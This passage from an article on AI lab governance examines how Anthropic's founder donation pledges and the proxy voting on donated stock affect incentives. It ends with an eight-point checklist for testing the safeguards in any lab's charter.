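Kahn reports that the Public Benefit Fund, which holds about 5% of the company's stock, will give to charities and may directly help people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs to it.

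The pledged money could do a great deal of good, and giving it away reduces the founders' personal reward for putting profit first. If releasing a model early added $100 billion to Anthropic's value, each founder's stake would rise by about $1.4 billion, of which they would keep around $280 million after honouring the pledge. That is still a lot of money, and a founder might care just as much about what the other $1.1 billion could do for a favourite cause. A founder who gives most of the money away can therefore be as eager for growth as one who keeps it all.

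Founders can also give away stock without giving up control. Lichtenberg writes that a founder can donate 98% of their shares and still have a say in the Class F vote. The Public Benefit Fund's Class N shares carry no ordinary vote. According to Rijo, two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies, which let him vote their shares. A charity in that position benefits when the company does well but cannot vote against a decision it thinks is reckless.

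Money can't repair some kinds of harm. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, $112 billion would pay for hospitals and vaccines, but the people who controlled the model's release could have prevented the pandemic by delaying it. A funder or journalist who wants to know whether a lab will act safely should therefore give much more weight to its voting rules than to its founders' generosity.

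### Checks to make on any lab's charter

A reader can test most labs' safeguards in an afternoon using the charter and the list of directors. If a lab is not publicly traded, the reader may have to ask it for some of the agreements, and can learn something from a refusal.

1. Collect every agreement that the charter mentions. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter referred to a voting agreement that outsiders could not read and that might have bound the trust's choice of directors.
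2. Write down who elects each director, who can remove them and which seats are empty. A right to appoint four of seven directors gives no majority if one of the four seats stays vacant.
3. Find every way to amend or cancel the mission safeguards, then concentrate on the easiest. If the founders have 50.1% of the votes and a change needs two-thirds, they need only a third of everyone else's votes. If it needs 85%, they need 70%.
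4. Ask who chooses the trustees or nonprofit directors, how long they serve and whether they may later work for the company. At least one should be able to assess a technical safety claim independently.
5. Look for a written power to delay or stop a release, with a named person or committee responsible for using it. A general duty to consider humanity is much easier to ignore.
6. Check what ends each special voting right. It may lapse on a fixed date, when founders leave, when they disagree or when somebody sells the share.
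7. Find out who can sue if the guardians of the mission do nothing. The best answer includes someone outside the company who has no shares in it and enough money to pay for a lawsuit.
8. Follow the votes attached to donated stock. If the chief executive still controls them, count them as the chief executive's votes.
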